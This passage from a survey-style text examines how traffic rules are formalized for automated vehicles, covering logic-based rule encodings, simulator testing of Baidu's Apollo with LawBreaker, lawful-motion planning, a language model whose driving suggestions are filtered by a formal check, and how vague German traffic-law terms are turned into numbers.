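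The five rules leave out much of what makes intersections dangerous. They do not cover pedestrians, cyclists, trams, buses or pedestrian crossings, so a driver who turns left across a cyclist's path breaks none of the rules. They also omit congestion, waiting inside the intersection, and signals from police officers, which override signs and lights. Finally, they assume that nothing blocks the ego vehicle's view.

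### Uncontrolled intersections in California

In *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, Karimi and Duggirala (2020) formalized right of way without temporal logic. They worked from California's official driver handbook, which explains state law to learners but is not the statute. They wrote the handbook's rules for intersections without signs or lights in first-order logic, in which a formula can refer to "some vehicle" or "every lane". They then translated these rules into an answer set program of about 150 lines. In answer set programming, a programmer lists facts and rules, and a solver works out which conclusions follow.

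The handbook tells drivers to yield to traffic already in the intersection, then to whoever arrived first and, if two vehicles arrived together, to the one on the right. The last of these becomes:

*V1 must yield to V2 if both are at the intersection, they arrived at the same time, and V2 is on the right of V1.*

Another rule requires V1 to stop if there is *some* vehicle V2 to which it must yield. MTL cannot express "some vehicle", so Maierhofer and colleagues put such statements inside their predicates and have the monitor evaluate the formula for each pair of vehicles. Karimi and Duggirala's program also determines what a vehicle must do now, so it can control the vehicle as well as check it.

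The handbook does not define "on the right". Karimi and Duggirala define it as an angle of between 30 and 150 degrees between the directions of the two approaches, measured anticlockwise from above. Under this definition, two streets at one intersection in Sacramento are on the right of a third.

"Yield" was harder to formalize because the handbook uses the word for different actions. At a yield sign it means slowing down and being ready to stop. In the fast lane it means moving over, and on a steep, narrow road it means reversing until the other vehicle can pass. Some rules also override others. For example, traffic on the through road goes first at a T-intersection, even if the vehicle on the side road is to its right. Karimi and Duggirala concluded that one has to formalize the rules for each type of intersection separately. This keeps each set of rules short, but it no longer shows which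 rules are exceptions to others.

The main drawback is the treatment of time. Answer set programming has no built-in "until" or "within three seconds", so each event is labelled with the number of the time step in which it happened. Two vehicles "arrive at the same time" if those numbers are equal. Suppose that each step lasts one second, and that car A arrives at 0.05 seconds and car B, on its right, at 0.95 seconds. Both arrive in the first step, so A must yield although it arrived almost a second earlier. If they arrive at 0.95 and 1.05 seconds instead, they are in different steps, and A goes first although it arrived only a tenth of a second earlier. Shorter steps make such cases rarer, but right of way can then depend on differences that no driver could notice.

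Karimi and Duggirala tested the program in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 120 vehicles in one town. CARLA normally lets vehicles through an uncontrolled intersection one at a time. The new rules let vehicles go at the same time if their paths did not cross, which increased the flow of traffic. The tests assume that every driver signals correctly and never reverses, and the researchers judged the results by watching the simulation. As a better test, they proposed comparing the program's output with the judgments of police officers, lawyers and legislators in later work.

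### Space in the Highway Code

The British Highway Code has 14 rules for road junctions. Gleifer Vaz Alves, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher first wrote three of them in LTL. Rule 170 tells drivers not to cross or join a road until there is a gap large enough to do so safely. In their formula, *gap* stands for such a gap and *crossing* for another road user who is crossing:

G((watch ∧ ¬crossing ∧ gap) → ((gap ∧ ¬crossing) U enter))

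The formula, reprinted in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Vaz Alves, 2021), almost reverses the rule. A driver who enters without a gap complies, because the formula's premise is never true. A cautious driver who sees a gap but lets it pass violates the formula, because the gap did not last until the vehicle entered. A version closer to the rule's text would be G(enter → (gap ∧ ¬crossing)).

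Schwammberger and Vaz Alves had a different concern, namely that LTL treats "safe gap" as a bare word. They developed Urban Spatial Logic for Traffic Rules, which describes how the space in front of a car is divided at a single moment. The atom re(E) stands for the space that car E occupies, *free* for empty space and *cs* for a part of the intersection. The symbol ⌢ ("chop") joins two stretches of road, one behind the other. A safe gap on the intersection ahead of car E is then

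(re(E) ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ ≥ size(E) ∧ cs)

From back to front, this describes the car before the intersection, then some empty road, and then an empty stretch of the intersection at least as long as the car, where ℓ is the length of the stretch. This arrangement is part of the formula, where a reader can check it, whereas in MTL it would have to be defined separately, as Maierhofer and colleagues do with their conflict area. The logic also distinguishes the space a car occupies from the space it *claims*, which it intends to use next, so a formula can express that two cars' intended paths overlap.

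The formula does not account for speed. It treats five metres of empty road as a safe gap for a five-metre car, even if a lorry is about to enter that space at 50 km/h. A separate check for overlapping claims can detect this conflict, provided that the ego vehicle has information about the lorry's intended path.

Pedestrians fit poorly into this model because its map has no pavements. Schwammberger and Vaz Alves represent a pedestrian as a fixed point on the road that appears when someone wants to cross and disappears afterwards. The formula therefore cannot distinguish people who are about to cross from people who have started, although the version of rule 170 they used gives priority only to the second group. *Traffic Scenario Logic* (2025), a spatial logic that works with the map format common in the car industry, leaves pedestrians out.

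Rule 172 requires drivers at a give-way sign to yield to traffic on the main road. For this rule, Schwammberger and Vaz Alves borrow a controller in which a car's priority grows the longer it waits. They add a penalty for cars at a give-way sign and a bonus for cars on the main road, and expect that main-road traffic will then always go first. But if a long wait can outweigh these adjustments, the waiting car eventually goes ahead of main-road traffic and breaks rule 172. Otherwise, it may wait forever in heavy traffic, which the growing priority was meant to prevent.

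### Rules as timed automata

The spatial formulas describe single moments, so they can't express order or time. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (Vaz Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) adds these with timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. A transition is possible only if its condition, called a guard, is true.

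For rule 170, the car starts in a state "away from the junction" and changes to "at the junction" when it comes within a set distance. It may start looking for a gap only if no pedestrian is ahead and no other road user's path conflicts with its own. It may enter the junction if both conditions still hold and the spatial formula for a safe gap is true. Otherwise it returns to "at the junction" and repeats the checks. The model uses a clock to require that the checks take between t1 and t2 seconds, because a real vehicle cannot complete them instantly.

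MTL can express the same time limits, but an automaton also shows what the vehicle should do next, which a program would have to work out from a formula. Researchers can also run automata for several rules side by side in a model checker, a program that searches all possible sequences of states. Vaz Alves and Schwammberger hoped to use a model checker called UPPAAL to find rules that conflict, such as the duty to stop at a red light and the permission to turn on a green arrow, but had not yet done so in 2022. They also gave no values for t1, t2, the distance to the junction or the size of a safe gap, which they said depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. Their paper presented the "Digital Highway Code" in its title as a plan and included diagrams for two rules.

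### All 307 rules, without the measurements

For *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and wrote those that matter for automated cars in Prolog, the language also used for the British Nationality Act program. They left out, for example, the rules for mobility scooters and the advice not to wear tinted glasses in poor visibility.

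A car sends the program RoTRA a list of its beliefs about the road and its intentions. RoTRA finds every rule whose conditions are on that list and returns the actions those rules call for. It labels each action "must" if it is a legal duty or "should" if it is advice, following the wording of the Highway Code. The labels let a car treat a broken law differently from a broken recommendation, which the MTL formulas for German intersections would not distinguish.

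In exchange for this breadth, RoTRA leaves the manufacturer to make the rules' terms concrete. Rule 226 requires headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", which it explains as generally less than 100 metres. The program represents this condition as a single entry, *visibilitySeriouslyReduced*, and the manufacturer decides when the car sends it. If the car sends it only when visibility is below 50 metres, this rule will not instruct it to switch on its headlights in fog with 80 metres of visibility.

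## From 2021: testing driving software against the formulas and using them on board

The highD and inD datasets contain recorded traffic, so the monitors could examine only the situations that happened to occur. With driving software, engineers can test any situation that a simulator can create, repeat the drive and change one detail at a time. If the software breaks a rule, its manufacturer can reproduce the fault and fix it. Mistakes in a formula also have more serious consequences when the formula is used for testing or on board. In a study of recorded traffic, a wrong formula distorts a percentage, but in a test it can lead engineers to look for a fault that does not exist, and in a moving vehicle it can trigger the brakes unnecessarily.

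### Chinese traffic law as a test for Apollo

Many simulator tests of driving software check only whether the vehicle reaches its destination without a collision, so a car that runs every red light on an empty road would pass. In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) instead tested Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, against the regulations that implement China's Road Traffic Safety Law.

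Their program, also called LawBreaker, uses a language based on STL, with variables that describe the scene from the driver's position. For example, *trafficLightAhead* gives the state of the next light, and *PriorityNPCAhead* is true if a vehicle with the right of way is ahead. An earlier test language required users to name the individual lights and vehicles on a map, so they had to rewrite each rule for every scenario. LawBreaker's rules work on any map, but much of the law is defined in the variables instead of the formula. Article 52 contains separate provisions on traffic from the right, turning vehicles and oncoming vehicles, but the formula covers all three with *PriorityNPCAhead*, so a lawyer would have to read the program code to find out who has priority.

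Sun and colleagues sorted the provisions that constrain an automated vehicle by whether their specification language could express each one and whether the simulator could test it.

| Provisions | Relevant | Expressible | Testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Vehicles | 40 | 37 | 21 |
| Motorways | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 57 | 24 |

They rejected three provisions as too vague, two on mountain roads and one that tells drivers to obey ferry staff. Most of the untestable provisions concern things missing from the simulator's maps, such as railway crossings and lights with arrows. Another requires the doors to be closed, which Apollo has no sensor to check.

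The count of 57 expressible provisions is weak evidence that vagueness is a minor obstacle, because a provision counts as expressible if the researchers can write *some* formula for it. For example, Article 42 tells drivers to pass a flashing yellow light after confirming that it is safe, and it is on the list because users can choose their own formula for "safe".

### Permissions turned into duties

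Article 38 allows vehicles to go on green, but turning vehicles must not hinder pedestrians or traffic going straight on. With shortened names, LawBreaker's formula is

G((green ∧ near-junction ∧ ¬priority-ahead) → F[0,2] moving)

*Near-junction* is true close to the stop line or the junction, *priority-ahead* is true if a vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, and *moving* means faster than 0.5 km/h. The interval counts time steps. A vehicle can violate this formula only by standing still, which the article does not forbid. If it drives into a group of crossing pedestrians while turning, *priority-ahead* is true, so the premise is false and the formula holds. The formula therefore requires the vehicle to move where the article only permits it to, and omits the duty to give way. The first LTL version of rule 170 of the Highway Code had much the same fault.

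The formula for yellow lights has two parts:

G(((yellow ∧ at-line) → F[0,2] moving) ∧ ((yellow ∧ near-line) → F[0,3] stopped))

A vehicle that has reached the stop line must move on, and one up to 3.5 units (presumably metres) before it must stop. A car at 50 km/h that is 3.5 metres from the line when the light changes would have to brake at about 28 m/s² to stop before the line, far beyond what road cars can do. However, the formula does not require the car to stop before the line, so a car that brakes hard and stops in the middle of the junction can satisfy the requirement to stop.

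### Searching for violations

LawBreaker first works out the ways a vehicle can break each formula. For example, a vehicle can violate G((a ∨ b) → c) in two ways, because either *a* or *b* may be true while *c* is false. The 24 testable provisions can be broken in 82 ways. LawBreaker expresses each way as a formula and searches for a scenario whose trace satisfies it.

The robustness of this formula measures how close a scenario came to a violation. Under a limit of 80 km/h, a drive that peaks at 78 km/h scores −2 and one that peaks at 60 km/h scores −20. A genetic algorithm keeps the scenarios closest to a violation, combines them and randomly changes positions, speeds, the time of day, the weather and the types of vehicles and pedestrians. When a scenario's robustness reaches zero or more, the program saves the scenario and continues with the remaining ways to commit a violation.

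Sun and colleagues compared the search with 420 random scenarios, using three traffic situations and four runs of 420 simulated drives for each.

| Situation | Apollo 6.0: search | Apollo 6.0: random | Apollo 5.0: search | Apollo 5.0: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction with lights | 25 | 21.25 | 23.5 | 21.25 |
| Overtaking slow or stationary vehicles | 25 | 20.25 | 16.25 | 14.75 |
| Intersection with lights | 23.5 | 18.75 | 24.5 | 23.75 |

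The figures are averages out of 82. The search always found more violations, but random scenarios found 80% to 97% as many. One likely reason is that many of the variables are either true or false. A scenario can get gradually closer to a speed of 80 km/h but not to a red light, so the robustness often gives the search little guidance.

Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of the 24 provisions, and version 5.0 broke 12 of those 14. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the more aggressive driving of the newer version, whose decisions rely on deep learning. They also report accidents in 77 scenarios with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. They count an accident under a provision if the drive also broke that provision, whether or not the violation caused the accident.

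### A hesitation at a yellow light

In one scenario, Apollo has just reached the stop line when the light turns yellow. It delays, then crosses the junction on red. The following trace is a simplified version with invented speeds.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| light | yellow | yellow | yellow | red | red | red | red | red |
| speed (km/h) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 20 |

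At step 0 the vehicle is at the line and the light is yellow, so the yellow-light formula requires it to be moving by step 2. It is not, so the formula fails. The red-light formula requires a vehicle near the line to be at a standstill at some point in the next three steps, unless it is turning right. This holds at step 3. At step 4 the vehicle is still near the line but has started to move, and it does not stop again by step 7, so the red-light formula fails too.

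LawBreaker reports two violations, but only the second is an offence under Article 38. The article lets a vehicle that has crossed the line continue on yellow and does not forbid it to wait. The first report is still useful to an engineer, because the hesitation led Apollo to cross on red. Sun and colleagues class some of the behaviour they found, such as remaining stationary at a green light, as inefficient rather than dangerous. But anyone who cites the 14 broken provisions as evidence of unlawful driving would first have to remove the cases in which Apollo only failed to do something the law permits.

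### What the simulator leaves out

A reproducible violation shows that the software *can* break the formula under the simulated conditions. It does not show how often this would happen on a road, because the program deliberately looks for difficult scenarios. Nor does a search that finds nothing establish compliance. Neither version of Apollo broke the formula for Article 52 on priority, which is

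G((no-lights ∧ at-junction) → F[0,2](stopped U ¬priority-ahead))

An "until" is true immediately if its second half is true. The conclusion therefore holds if no vehicle with priority is ahead at some point in the next two steps. A car that pulls out in front of such a vehicle and gets past it within two steps complies without having stopped.

The simulator also gave Apollo's obstacle module the true positions of other road users, as Baidu recommended, because the perception software was still under development. The tests therefore cover the decisions Apollo makes when it has correct information about the scene. Delays between the simulator and Apollo could also have caused some faults. Sun and colleagues reproduced each problem at least three times, but concede that they cannot rule out the simulator as the cause.

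In 2021, Zhang and colleagues had instead analysed the code of driving software to check it against rules that depend on the scenario. Such an analysis can cover situations that no test includes, but its results depend on how well it represents the code, whereas a simulation runs the software itself.

### Predicting that another driver will break a rule

Motion planners often assume that other drivers will obey the rules. This assumption fails when a driver is about to run a red light, and a monitor that reports the offence afterwards is too late to help the planner react. In *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* (2021), Gressenbuch and Althoff trained neural networks to predict rule violations several time steps ahead.

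Three of the Munich motorway rules, on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits, were rewritten in STL. The inputs include the robustness of the rules and their predicates, meaning the margin by which each is met or missed, because a shrinking margin can warn of a violation while the driver is still obeying the rule.

To combine quantities with different units, Gressenbuch and Althoff scaled distances along the road to a range of ±200 metres and speeds to ±69.44 m/s (about 250 km/h). If the scaling is linear, a gap that is 20 metres too short counts as much as driving 25 km/h too fast, an equivalence that has no basis in traffic law.

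Gressenbuch and Althoff trained the networks on highD, where violations are much rarer than lawful driving. They kept every example of a violation and discarded lawful ones until violations made up 40% of the training data. The output of a network trained on this mixture needs correcting before it can be read as the probability of a violation on a real road. Predicting violations directly often worked better than predicting each vehicle's path and running a monitor on it. A predicted path can be accurate to within a metre and still fall on the wrong side of a rule's threshold.

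Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to the ego vehicle. A learned model predicts whether the vehicle will break German motorway rules, and the planner penalises predicted violations when it compares possible motions.

### Removing unlawful motions before planning

A monitor can reject a planned motion but cannot generate a better one. In *Computing Specification-Compliant Reachable Sets for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles* (2021), Irani Liu and Althoff instead calculated which motions are lawful before the planner chooses one.

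The calculation starts from the reachable set, which contains every combination of position and speed the ego vehicle could have at a given time. Suppose the vehicle drives at 20 m/s and can accelerate or brake at up to 6 m/s², at a constant rate during each one-second step. After one second it has travelled between 17 and 23 metres and has a speed between 14 and 26 m/s. A speed limit of 22 m/s rules out accelerations above 2 m/s², so the vehicle can have travelled at most 21 metres. If another car's rear bumper will then be 19 metres ahead of where the ego vehicle's front bumper started, positions beyond that point are removed too. The next step starts from the remaining combinations of position and speed.

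Irani Liu and Althoff divide each set into pieces according to predicates from the Munich motorway rules, such as "behind vehicle 1" or "below the speed limit for this type of vehicle". They label each piece with the predicates that are true in it and discard the pieces that violate the rules. When the rule on unnecessary braking forbids hard braking, the program instead calculates the next set with a smaller range of decelerations.

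The 2021 version could require a condition to hold during a fixed interval, but it lacked some MTL operators. *Specification-Compliant Driving Corridors for Motion Planning of Automated Vehicles* (Irani Liu and Althoff, 2023) added model checking so that the method could handle rules in MTL.

Exact reachable sets take too much computation, so the program uses slightly larger ones. If the larger set is empty, no lawful motion exists under the prediction. Otherwise, one may exist, but the planner still has to find it and check that the vehicle can drive it.

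In *No More Traffic Tickets*, a tutorial for lawyers and engineers, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) combine these methods. They criticize current software for scattering traffic rules across many components, and want the rules kept in one place and enforced with formal methods. They also argue that a vehicle's compliance can be fully controlled unless other road users break the rules. This requires that the vehicle start from a lawful state, perceive the scene correctly and be able to obey all the applicable rules together. One of the first systems to build on the tutorial encountered a case where it could not obey two rules at once.

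### A language model proposes, a formal check decides

That system, SanDRA (Lin, Illing and Althoff, *SANDRA*, 2025), gives a large language model a description of the traffic in words, and the model returns a ranked list of manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre combines a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right), which gives 12 possible pairs. SanDRA translates each pair into a version of LTL for finite traces. For example, "stop" becomes F G standstill, which means that the vehicle eventually stands still and stays still until the planning period ends.

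SanDRA adds the rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits to this formula and calculates the reachable set. It selects the first pair on the list whose set never becomes empty. If every pair fails, the vehicle follows a fail-safe plan, typically an emergency stop. Lin and colleagues define braking as justified when the vehicle carries out its fail-safe plan, so the software's decision to make an emergency stop is also the legal justification for it.

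In one example, the ego vehicle approaches a German intersection at 28 km/h, behind another car, with the instruction to "drive faster". OpenAI's GPT-4o first suggests accelerating into the right-hand lane, second, moving there at constant speed, and third, slowing down in the current lane. The check rejects the first two suggestions because they lead to a collision. The third avoids a collision but fails once the traffic rules are included, because the vehicle is already going too fast to obey both the rule on safe distance and the rule against abrupt braking. SanDRA then brings the vehicle to a standstill.

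The formal check took 0.033 seconds on average. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel 154 metres. A small Qwen3 model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds. Trying all 12 pairs in random order without a language model took longer than checking three suggestions from the model, but less time than waiting for the model to make them. The model's ranking can make the result more natural or closer to what a passenger wants, but the drive's safety depends on the check.

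Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model, in a motorway simulator. Each run had 30 steps of 0.2 seconds. The table gives the results for dense traffic on four lanes, averaged over 30 runs. "Likeliest" means SanDRA assumed the most probable motion of each vehicle, and "all" means it allowed for every motion it classed as possible.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps with safe distance | Steps without unnecessary braking | Distance | Fail-safe steps |
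|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 12.1 | 14.7 | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, likeliest | 73.3% | 17.5 | 19.5 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, likeliest, with rules | 96.7% | 27.2 | 26.3 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all | 100% | 21.4 | 14.3 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, all, with rules | 100% | 27.7 | 23.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

None of the systems exceeded the speed limit. DiLu's low figures for the other two rules are partly due to its collisions, since a run that ends early has fewer steps in which to comply. Even so, SanDRA with rules kept a safe distance in 92% of its steps, against 64% of DiLu's collision-free steps. To do this, it used emergency manoeuvres in about a quarter of all steps, mostly because many runs began with the ego vehicle already too close to the car ahead.

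The published figures for complying with all the rules at once are inconsistent with those for each rule. In the last row, the vehicle broke the distance rule in 2.3 steps and the braking rule in 6.1, so it must have complied with all the rules in at least 21.6 of the 30 steps. Lin and colleagues give 20.9, and the discrepancy is larger in lighter traffic.

A simulator can also be paused until the language model answers. SanDRA updated its decision five times per simulated second, but GPT-4o takes almost six seconds to produce one answer, and an entire run lasts only six seconds. On a road, the traffic would have changed before the answer arrived.

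### Wrong predictions and missed signs

On board, formulas about the future depend on predictions of what other drivers will do. When SanDRA relied on their most likely motion without checking the rules, it crashed in about a quarter of the runs in dense traffic. Allowing for every possible motion prevented the collisions, but the vehicle then braked for events that never happened, and the number of steps without unnecessary braking fell from 19.5 to 14.3. A cautious prediction can therefore make a vehicle break the rule against unnecessary braking to be certain of keeping another rule.

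Even "every possible motion" depends on assumptions about how hard other vehicles can accelerate and which rules they follow. The guarantee no longer applies if a driver violates those assumptions, such as by driving the wrong way on a motorway.

Perception errors can change a verdict even when the prediction is perfect. Under the 2020 parameters of Maierhofer and colleagues, two cars travelling at 30 m/s need a gap of 11.1 metres. If the sensors read 30 m/s but the car ahead is travelling at 28.5 m/s, the required gap is actually 15.3 metres, so a gap of 13 metres passes the check although it violates the rule.

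A missed object is worse, because it can prevent a rule from applying at all. Manas and colleagues describe how small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If the monitor gets its data from the same network, it evaluates the premise "there is a stop sign" as false and reports compliance even when the car drives through without stopping. Sun and colleagues gave their formulas the same information as Apollo, to avoid faulting it for ignoring information it lacked. This is a fair way to judge Apollo's decisions, but it cannot show whether the vehicle obeyed a sign that the software failed to detect.

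Mehdipour and colleagues review two logics that deal with uncertain perception explicitly. Timed Quality Temporal Logic expresses requirements for the perception software itself. For example, software that classifies an object as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 must still do so with a probability above 0.6 in the next five frames. This detects unstable classifications but not consistently wrong ones. Chance Constrained Temporal Logic replaces "the gap is large enough" with "the gap is large enough with a probability of at least 1 − δ". Engineers have to choose δ, and even a small value can allow many errors, because a vehicle that checks its distance ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour.

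*Knowledge-Based Monitoring for Checking Law and Regulation Compliance* argues that vehicles need monitoring during operation because they can meet far more situations than anyone can test in advance. In June 2026, *Explainable Compliance in AD*, a talk at the trade conference Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo, still described continuously evaluating traffic law inside a vehicle as an "emerging concept". A monitor in the vehicle would at least operate in real traffic instead of among simulated drivers. To detect a stop sign that the vehicle's cameras missed, it would also need a source independent of them, such as a map that contains the sign.

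## Vague terms and who may fix their meaning

All the rule sets described so far contain numbers that researchers chose because the traffic code gave none, such as the three seconds for recovering from a cut-in or the eight vehicles that make traffic "dense". A poor choice can lead a vehicle's own monitor to report driving as lawful when the police record an offence. From about 2022, researchers paid more attention to who should decide what the vague words mean, and on what authority.

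### What a vague provision leaves out

Some provisions lack only a number, some lack a definition, some depend on a driver's reasons, and some state a general duty. The table shows where the missing content comes from today.

| What is missing | Provision | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Sufficient" side gap when overtaking, § 5(4) StVO | The StVO itself for pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders |
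| Number | "Substantially higher speed" when overtaking, § 5(2) StVO | A court ruling |
| Number | Distance to the vehicle ahead, § 4(1) StVO | A rule of thumb and a table of fines |
| Definition | "Overtaking" | A court ruling |
| Definition | "Dense traffic" | Nothing yet except researchers' own thresholds |
| Reasons | Braking hard without "compelling reason", § 4(1) StVO; driving slowly without "good reason", § 3(2) StVO | Courts, case by case |
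| General duty | Care and consideration, § 1 StVO | Courts, case by case |
| General duty | "Careful and competent" driving, UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No measurable standard in the Act |

A vague rule is easiest to make precise when all it lacks is a number. The current text of § 5(4), reprinted in the *Bußgeldkatalog 2025* (2025) of the Hessisches Wirtschaftsministerium, the economics ministry of the German state of Hesse, requires motor vehicles to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders in built-up areas, and 2 metres elsewhere. For all other road users, the distance must still be "sufficient". Keeping this vague term is useful. When e-scooters first appeared on German roads, "sufficient" covered them immediately, whereas a formula listing only pedestrians and cyclists would have needed an amendment.

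Even a precise number such as the 1.5-metre minimum gap depends on definitions, because it applies only to overtaking. Rizaldi and colleagues defined overtaking as requiring a change of lane, so the minimum gap would not apply to a car that squeezes past a cyclist within one lane. Unlike an unsuitable threshold, which misjudges cases near the limit, an unsuitable definition can exclude the cases the rule was written for.

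Reasons are harder to replace with a number. For the ban on driving slowly without good reason, Maierhofer and colleagues use a speed difference. Unless a slow vehicle is ahead, the ego vehicle must drive less than 54 km/h below the highest speed that the signs, the visibility and the vehicle type allow. The formula therefore allows a lorry limited to 80 km/h to drive at 27 km/h on an empty motorway. Where there is no speed limit, the formula assumes 132 km/h, so a car driving to the next exit at 70 km/h with a damaged tyre breaks the rule. An exception for tyre damage would cover this driver but not one with a loose roof box. § 3(2) covers both because whoever decides the case judges whether the reason is good.

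General duties cover what the specific rules miss. A driver who follows every specific rule can still soak a pedestrian by driving through a puddle. The federal fine regulation, the *Bußgeldkatalog-Verordnung* (2013) of the Bundesministerium für Verkehr, sets fines of €10 for annoying someone more than the circumstances make unavoidable, €20 for obstructing, €30 for endangering and €35 for harming someone. The fine depends on the outcome, but the regulation doesn't define the "care required in traffic" that the driver failed to take. One could write a formula for puddles, but no finite list of formulas would cover everything this duty covers.

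The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety benchmark and leaves the details to a statement of safety principles. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), a vehicle travels "legally" under the Act if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A monitor could help estimate this risk by counting infractions per thousand kilometres. The vague word would then be "acceptably", which would describe the risk of a whole fleet rather than a single manoeuvre.

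### A gap that the formula allows and the fine table punishes

The distance rule shows how much can depend on one missing number. With the 0.3-second reaction time and the decelerations that Maierhofer and colleagues assume, two vehicles at 30 m/s (108 km/h) need a gap of

30 · 0.3 + 30²/(2 · 10) − 30²/(2 · 10.5) = 9 + 45 − 42.9 = 11.1 metres

With a reaction time of one second, the first term becomes 30 and the gap 32.1 metres.

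German drivers learn a different rule. The gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h, or 54 metres at 108 km/h. Fines depend on the actual gap, expressed in tenths of that half-speedometer figure. The table below gives the standard penalties for speeds above 100 and up to 130 km/h, as listed by the Hessisches Wirtschaftsministerium in December 2025. The top row comes from the federal regulation.

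| Gap, in tenths of half the speedometer reading | At 108 km/h | As a time gap | Standard penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more, but shorter than required | 27 m or more | 0.9 s or more | €35 |
| less than 5 | under 27 m | under 0.9 s | €75, 1 point |
| less than 4 | under 21.6 m | under 0.72 s | €100, 1 point |
| less than 3 | under 16.2 m | under 0.54 s | €160, 2 points, 1-month driving ban |
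| less than 2 | under 10.8 m | under 0.36 s | €240, 2 points, 2-month driving ban |
| less than 1 | under 5.4 m | under 0.18 s | €320, 2 points, 3-month driving ban |

The regulation as amended in August 2026 still treats gaps below a quarter of the speedometer reading (five tenths of half) more severely, and still provides for driving bans in the "less than 3" row and the rows below it.

So the formula allows a gap for which a human driver would normally be fined €160, given two points and banned from driving for a month. The same is true at other speeds. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, the formula requires a time gap of 0.37 seconds at 100 km/h and 0.43 seconds at 200 km/h, which is always below the 0.54-second limit for a driving ban. The version with a one-second reaction time avoids the bans, but the 32.1 metres it requires at 108 km/h is still well short of 54 metres, half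 the speedometer reading. A police officer who takes half the speedometer reading as the required distance could charge the driver €35.

When the vehicle ahead is much slower, the formula is stricter than the fine table, because it takes both vehicles' speeds into account and the table uses only the speed of the vehicle behind. An ego vehicle travelling at 108 km/h behind a lorry at 80 km/h would need a gap of 30.5 metres, although the heavier fines start only below 27 metres.

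The formula may still be closer to the purpose of § 4(1), which is to let a driver stop in time. If an automated vehicle reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², it can stop in time from 11.1 metres. The fine table's heading refers to failing to keep the "required" distance, so a manufacturer could argue that 11.1 metres was all the law required of its vehicle. The regulation also describes its fines as standard rates for ordinary circumstances, and a court could decide that a machine with fast reactions is not an ordinary circumstance.

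That argument depends on the brakes as much as on the reaction time. If worn tyres reduce the ego vehicle's deceleration to 8 m/s² while the vehicle ahead can still brake at 10.5 m/s², the required gap doubles to 22.4 metres. The manufacturer would have to show that its assumptions held for that vehicle on that road at that moment. Police often measure gaps from motorway bridges, where they cannot observe a vehicle's reaction time.

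The regulation also doubles standard rates above €55 for intentional offences. A person who follows too closely may have been inattentive, but a manufacturer that programs a gap of 11.1 metres has chosen it. The regulation also imposes driving bans for gross violations of a driver's duties, and it is unclear how a court would apply them when software drove the car.

### Precise records and user-defined parameters

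Both sides in a dispute could accept a recorded gap of 11.1 metres and still disagree about whether it was enough. This counts against the view of Althoff's group that good recordings make vague rules unnecessary.

Maierhofer and colleagues list the numbers that settle such disagreements in a table of 24 "user-defined parameters". A few, such as 80 km/h for lorries, have an official basis, but most do not, including the reaction time and both decelerations. If one manufacturer enters a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and another enters one second, the same drive with a 20-metre gap at 108 km/h is lawful for the first and unlawful for the second. A manufacturer whose vehicles fail the check could also make them pass by entering a shorter reaction time.

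The choice affects other road users too. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that strict compliance need not slow traffic down, because automated vehicles react faster than people. At 108 km/h, a lane of five-metre cars could in theory carry about 6,700 vehicles an hour with 11.1-metre gaps, compared with about 1,800 with 54-metre gaps. Shorter gaps increase capacity but carry risk for passengers and neighbouring drivers. Whether they should accept that risk is a political decision, and it would be odd to record it only as a software setting.

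The group argues more convincingly that precise rules are possible. The side gap for cyclists shows that a legislature can replace a vague word with a number. Numbers can also be taken from human driving, as Manas and colleagues report. Yu and colleagues proposed deriving thresholds from large collections of recorded traffic, for example by analysing hundreds of lane changes to find how far a vehicle normally deviates sideways before it interferes with others. McLachlan and colleagues allowed a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match actual enforcement.

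Manas and colleagues compare this to how courts judge what is reasonable, but common behaviour can be unlawful. In the highD recordings, 37% of vehicles failed even the lenient distance formula, so a threshold based on what most drivers do would legalize much of the tailgating that is now subject to fines. A threshold based on enforcement practice has the same weakness. The German table of fines starts at the first km/h over the limit, so a car that uses a 5% tolerance and drives at 136 km/h where 130 is allowed commits an offence, even if nobody pursues it.

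### One interpretation, agreed with lawyers

Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center doubted that formulas could ever match the law exactly. They worked with a car manufacturer, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems to formalize the StVO for motorways. They describe the work in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*, part of the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2022).

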